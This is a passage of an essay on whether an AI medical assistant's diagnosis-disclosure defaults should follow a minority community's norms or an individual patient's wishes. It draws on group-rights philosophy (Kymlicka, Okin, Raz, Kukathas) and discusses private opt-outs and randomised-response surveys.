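| Personal choice | Each patient | Replaces the default if the patient asks |

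Here the community decides what happens to patients who express no wish. This gives it real power, since many people never change a default, but a patient can override the default by stating a wish. The first layer excludes (d), telling the family first, because the patient would have no chance to stop the disclosure. If the community's layer came above the patient's, the assistant would put the community's norm ahead of the patient's stated wish.

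### Decisions and people that cross the boundaries

Separate rules work reasonably well for a conversation with one patient and her relatives, but they can't govern decisions that affect everyone. If the assistant also manages the hospital's waiting list, moving one patient up moves another down. One community might want to put parents of young children first, and the other might want to put the oldest patients first. There is only one list, so the hospital still needs a voting or veto rule.

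Leibo and colleagues recognise that communities also press their norms on outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding or an environmental group lobbies for rules that bind whole industries. They leave such conflicts to negotiation, legislatures and courts. That is sensible, but it means customisation postpones some of the hardest disagreements without resolving them.

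Members of a family may also belong to different communities, and one person may belong to several. A patient from the majority who married into the minority may expect privacy while his wife's relatives expect to be present. Another patient may belong to the minority, a church and a patients' association with its own policy. Five overlapping communities can produce 32 combinations of membership, and no developer could gather good data on every one. The patient could choose which community's default to use, but then an individual's choice decides which communal norm applies.

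The smallest communities are likely to end up with the general default, which usually suits the majority. Models already predict these communities' preferences less well, and dividing people more finely makes each group smaller.

Even for larger groups, customisation can change the community it is meant to serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* reports the criticism that cultural groups change over time and have no clear boundaries, so granting rights to a group may itself create the group and fix its membership. Software could do the same. Some minority patients may bring the whole family to the clinic, while others bring only a spouse. Once the clinic's system has a setting for "minority patients", one of these habits becomes the official practice.

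### A patient who wants to hear the news alone

Suppose Mara belongs to the minority and wants to hear her diagnosis alone. If the 70 had imposed (a) on everybody, she would have heard it alone. Under (c), she still can if she objects. Under (d), her relatives would know before she did, so an objection would come too late.

The right to object under (c) can be weaker than it looks. If the assistant asks Mara for her decision while her father is in the room, she can object only by rejecting him to his face. She may stay silent instead, and the assistant would record her silence as consent. For the right to be useful, the assistant has to ask her beforehand and in private.

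Mara belongs to what philosophers call an internal minority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on multiculturalism, the people most at risk within minority groups include religious dissenters, sexual minorities, women and children. Protecting the group from outsiders can give its more powerful members more control over them. Leaders may also exaggerate how united the group is, because a united group has a stronger case for special treatment.

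Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of rights that a group might claim. External protections are rights against the larger society, meant to reduce the group's vulnerability to the majority's economic and political power. Internal restrictions are rights against the group's own members. He thinks liberals should support external protections and reject internal restrictions.

The 30 are asking for an external protection if they demand that the developer stop using (a) as the default for their patients, and for an internal restriction if they demand that the assistant refuse Mara's request. Policy (c) gives them only the external protection, while (d) gives them both.

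Feminist critics reply that the two often occur together, because a community that governs itself can write rules that burden some of its members. The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, admitted the children of men who married outsiders but excluded the children of women who did. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not hear a mother's challenge, largely because hearing it would intrude on the tribe's self-government. Similarly, if the minority's health council writes the assistant's instructions, those instructions can both block the majority's default and prevent Mara from opting out.

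### Whether the right belongs to the community or its members

A claim on behalf of a community also depends on who is supposed to hold the right. *Group Rights* distinguishes two accounts. On the corporate account, the group holds the right as a single entity with its own moral standing, much as a football club remains the same club when its players change. On the collective account, the members hold the right together, but none holds it individually.

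The philosopher Joseph Raz gives three conditions for a collective right. It must rest on the interests of human beings. These must be interests that people have, as members of a group, in a public good. No single member's interest can be enough by itself to impose a duty on someone else. For example, one family's wish to attend appointments probably wouldn't oblige a hospital to redesign its assistant, but the shared interest of 30 people might.

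If the minority's right is corporate, its council could exercise the right without regard to Mara. Critics fear that on such matters the wishes of individuals "will simply pass unrecognised". A collective right is harder to use against her because it rests partly on her own interests, but it doesn't protect her completely. Raz allows interests to be added together, so somebody could argue that the interests of the other 29 outweigh hers.

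Denise Réaume's account of participatory goods offers Mara a better defence. These are goods that people can enjoy only if others enjoy them too, such as friendship, a team game or a shared culture. Réaume thinks only groups can have rights to them, but she holds that those rights apply against outsiders, who must not interfere and may have to help. She doesn't think a group may force reluctant members to take part, and some of these goods would lose their value if it did. A family shares something valuable when it gathers around a patient who welcomes it. If the assistant brings relatives in against Mara's wishes, it doesn't create the shared good that the community wanted to protect.

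### Who speaks for the community and who checks it

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin was concerned about who gets to describe a group's traditions. In a 2001 talk, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, she said that anyone who claims rights for a group must consult its women, not just its elders or men. One of her examples is an Indian Muslim woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years and left her without an income. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims objected to the court interpreting their religious law, and in 1986 the government passed a law that overturned the ruling. Indian courts later interpreted that law more favourably to women, but the episode illustrates how defending a group against outsiders can harm one of its members.

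Okin also drew on the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that people's ability to leave affects how much say they have while they stay. A husband who can divorce more easily than his wife has more power in the decisions they make together. If Mara depends on her relatives for a home, she may have little influence over her community's policy, and may not answer honestly when they can hear her.

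Okin thought that groups seeking official recognition should first make their practices consistent with basic equality between men and women. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, calls this "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive". He adds that outsiders can misread what women in a minority are doing. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands, for example, freely chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. A patient who brings her father to the clinic may likewise be making her own choice, so a developer shouldn't assume that everyone who follows (c) is under pressure.

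Even a fair limit on a community's power needs someone to enforce it. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, Kymlicka (1998) explains that many Native American leaders accept human rights but don't want the US Supreme Court to review their tribes' decisions, because the court had helped justify the seizure of their land and no Native American had sat on it. Kymlicka suggests an impartial body, perhaps an international one, that would examine both how a tribe treats its members and how the state treats the tribe.

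A developer whose customers are mostly from the majority would face similar distrust. An independent panel could hear Mara's complaints about the health council and the council's complaints about the developer. Kymlicka gives another reason to hear both kinds of complaint. He thinks some minorities restrict their own members because the larger society has denied them any other way to protect their culture. A community that has repeatedly lost to the majority over (a) might press people like Mara harder to keep its practice alive.

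Halley's *Culture Constrains* calls the dispute between Okin and Kymlicka "less philosophical than empirical", since it depends on how often and how seriously cultural rights harm women. A developer could partly answer that question for an AI system by finding out who wants an exception to their community's norms and whether they can get one.

### Leaving the community or only its setting

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas rejects group rights. He thinks individuals have a right to form and leave associations, and that the state should be indifferent to what those associations do. As *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains, the title of Kukathas's book *The Liberal Archipelago* compares a liberal society to a sea containing many islands, each with its own rules. People who don't want to comply with an island's rules can leave or face exclusion. On this view,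 the society is liberal because people can move between islands, even if some islands are illiberal.

This gives communities great freedom without asking outsiders to judge them. Kukathas accepts the serious drawback that it means tolerating communities that leave children illiterate, enforce arranged marriages or deny their members ordinary medical care. Such a community might adopt (d), and on his view Mara's remedy would be to leave.

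But a formal right to leave may be of little use to her. Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) examines whether people can realistically leave their group. People don't choose their ethnic or linguistic group, and those around them may treat their membership as permanent. If they leave, they can also lose their family, language and livelihood. Hutterite colonies are religious communities that own their property in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim by expelled members of one colony for a share of its assets, so although they could leave, they had to start again with nothing.

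An AI system can let people reject one of their community's norms without leaving the community. Mara can change one setting and remain a daughter, neighbour and member of her congregation. That would be better than having to choose between obeying and leaving, but only if the change is private. If her relatives can see it, she risks some of the same penalties as somebody who leaves.

Easy exit can also weaken criticism from within, as Hirschman warned. Suppose 10 of the 18 people who privately prefer (b) opt out of the community's setting, and the developer stops counting their answers. Of the 20 people still counted, 12 prefer (c). Measured support for (c) rises from 40% to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind. The developer should therefore keep counting people who opt out when it measures what the community wants.

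### Following the member or the community

The best case for following the community is that a shared practice can't survive if every member treats it as optional. Relatives in the minority may arrange their work and savings around caring for one another, and they can't provide that care if they don't know who is ill. Mara has accepted such care and will probably need it again. If the assistant always lets the individual decide, it also applies the majority's view of illness where the two communities disagree. The minority can reasonably see this as one more individualist default, even if the assistant's designers call it a neutral limit.

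The best case for following Mara's wishes is that the diagnosis is about her body and she will have to live with it. Her relatives' duties are meant to benefit her, so her refusal is strong evidence about whether they are fulfilling them. The community doesn't need the assistant to enforce its norm, because it can still try to persuade her, appeal to her promises or tell her that she is behaving badly.

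Telling Mara's family against her wishes is also the worse mistake because it can't be undone, whereas if the assistant tells only Mara and she regrets it, she can call her family that evening. This difference seems to settle who should be told. The assistant should use (c) as the minority's default, but follow Mara's wish when she expresses one. It could ask whether she would like help telling her relatives later, but it shouldn't press her.

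That answer doesn't give members authority over everything their community does. If Mara asked the assistant to stop recommending (c) to other patients, she would be trying to change a common rule and should have to persuade the others. If she had an infectious disease or an inherited condition, the danger to her relatives' health might give them a claim to some information, but families in the majority would have the same claim.

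### Finding dissent without exposing dissenters

A developer who lets a community set its own default should check how much support it has and whether members can avoid it:

- Measure agreement within the community, and ask separately about expectations and personal wishes. In the running example, 27 of the 30 expect one another to follow (c), but only 12 personally prefer it to (b). Two randomly chosen members would agree about the expectation 81% of the time and about their own preference only 50% of the time.
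- Report dissent beside the norm, including differences between women and men or between older and younger members.
- Let patients opt out in private. The assistant could spend a few minutes alone with every patient before including anyone else, so that a private conversation reveals nothing about who asked for one. If relatives ask about a patient's settings, it should say that it doesn't discuss them with anyone.
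- Repeat the survey and let members appeal to someone outside both the developer and the community's leadership.

Reporting dissent can expose the dissenters. If only four young women belong to the community and the report says that one of them wants to hear bad news alone, her relatives may guess who she is. Survey researchers sometimes use randomised response to avoid this. Each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is sincere, but the researcher can estimate how many people would truthfully answer "yes".

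Suppose six of the 30 want to hear a diagnosis alone. All six will say "yes" however their coins land, and about 12 of the other 24 will say it because their coins land heads. Doubling the 18 expected answers and subtracting 30 gives the correct six. But the coin flips alone give that estimate a standard error of about five people, so a single survey could easily produce an estimate near zero or nearly 12. In a community of 3,000 with the same proportion of dissenters, the standard error would be less than 2% of the population. In a very small community, a developer may be unable to measure dissent both precisely and safely. This is a good reason to offer every patient a private opt-out, even if the survey finds nobody who wants one.
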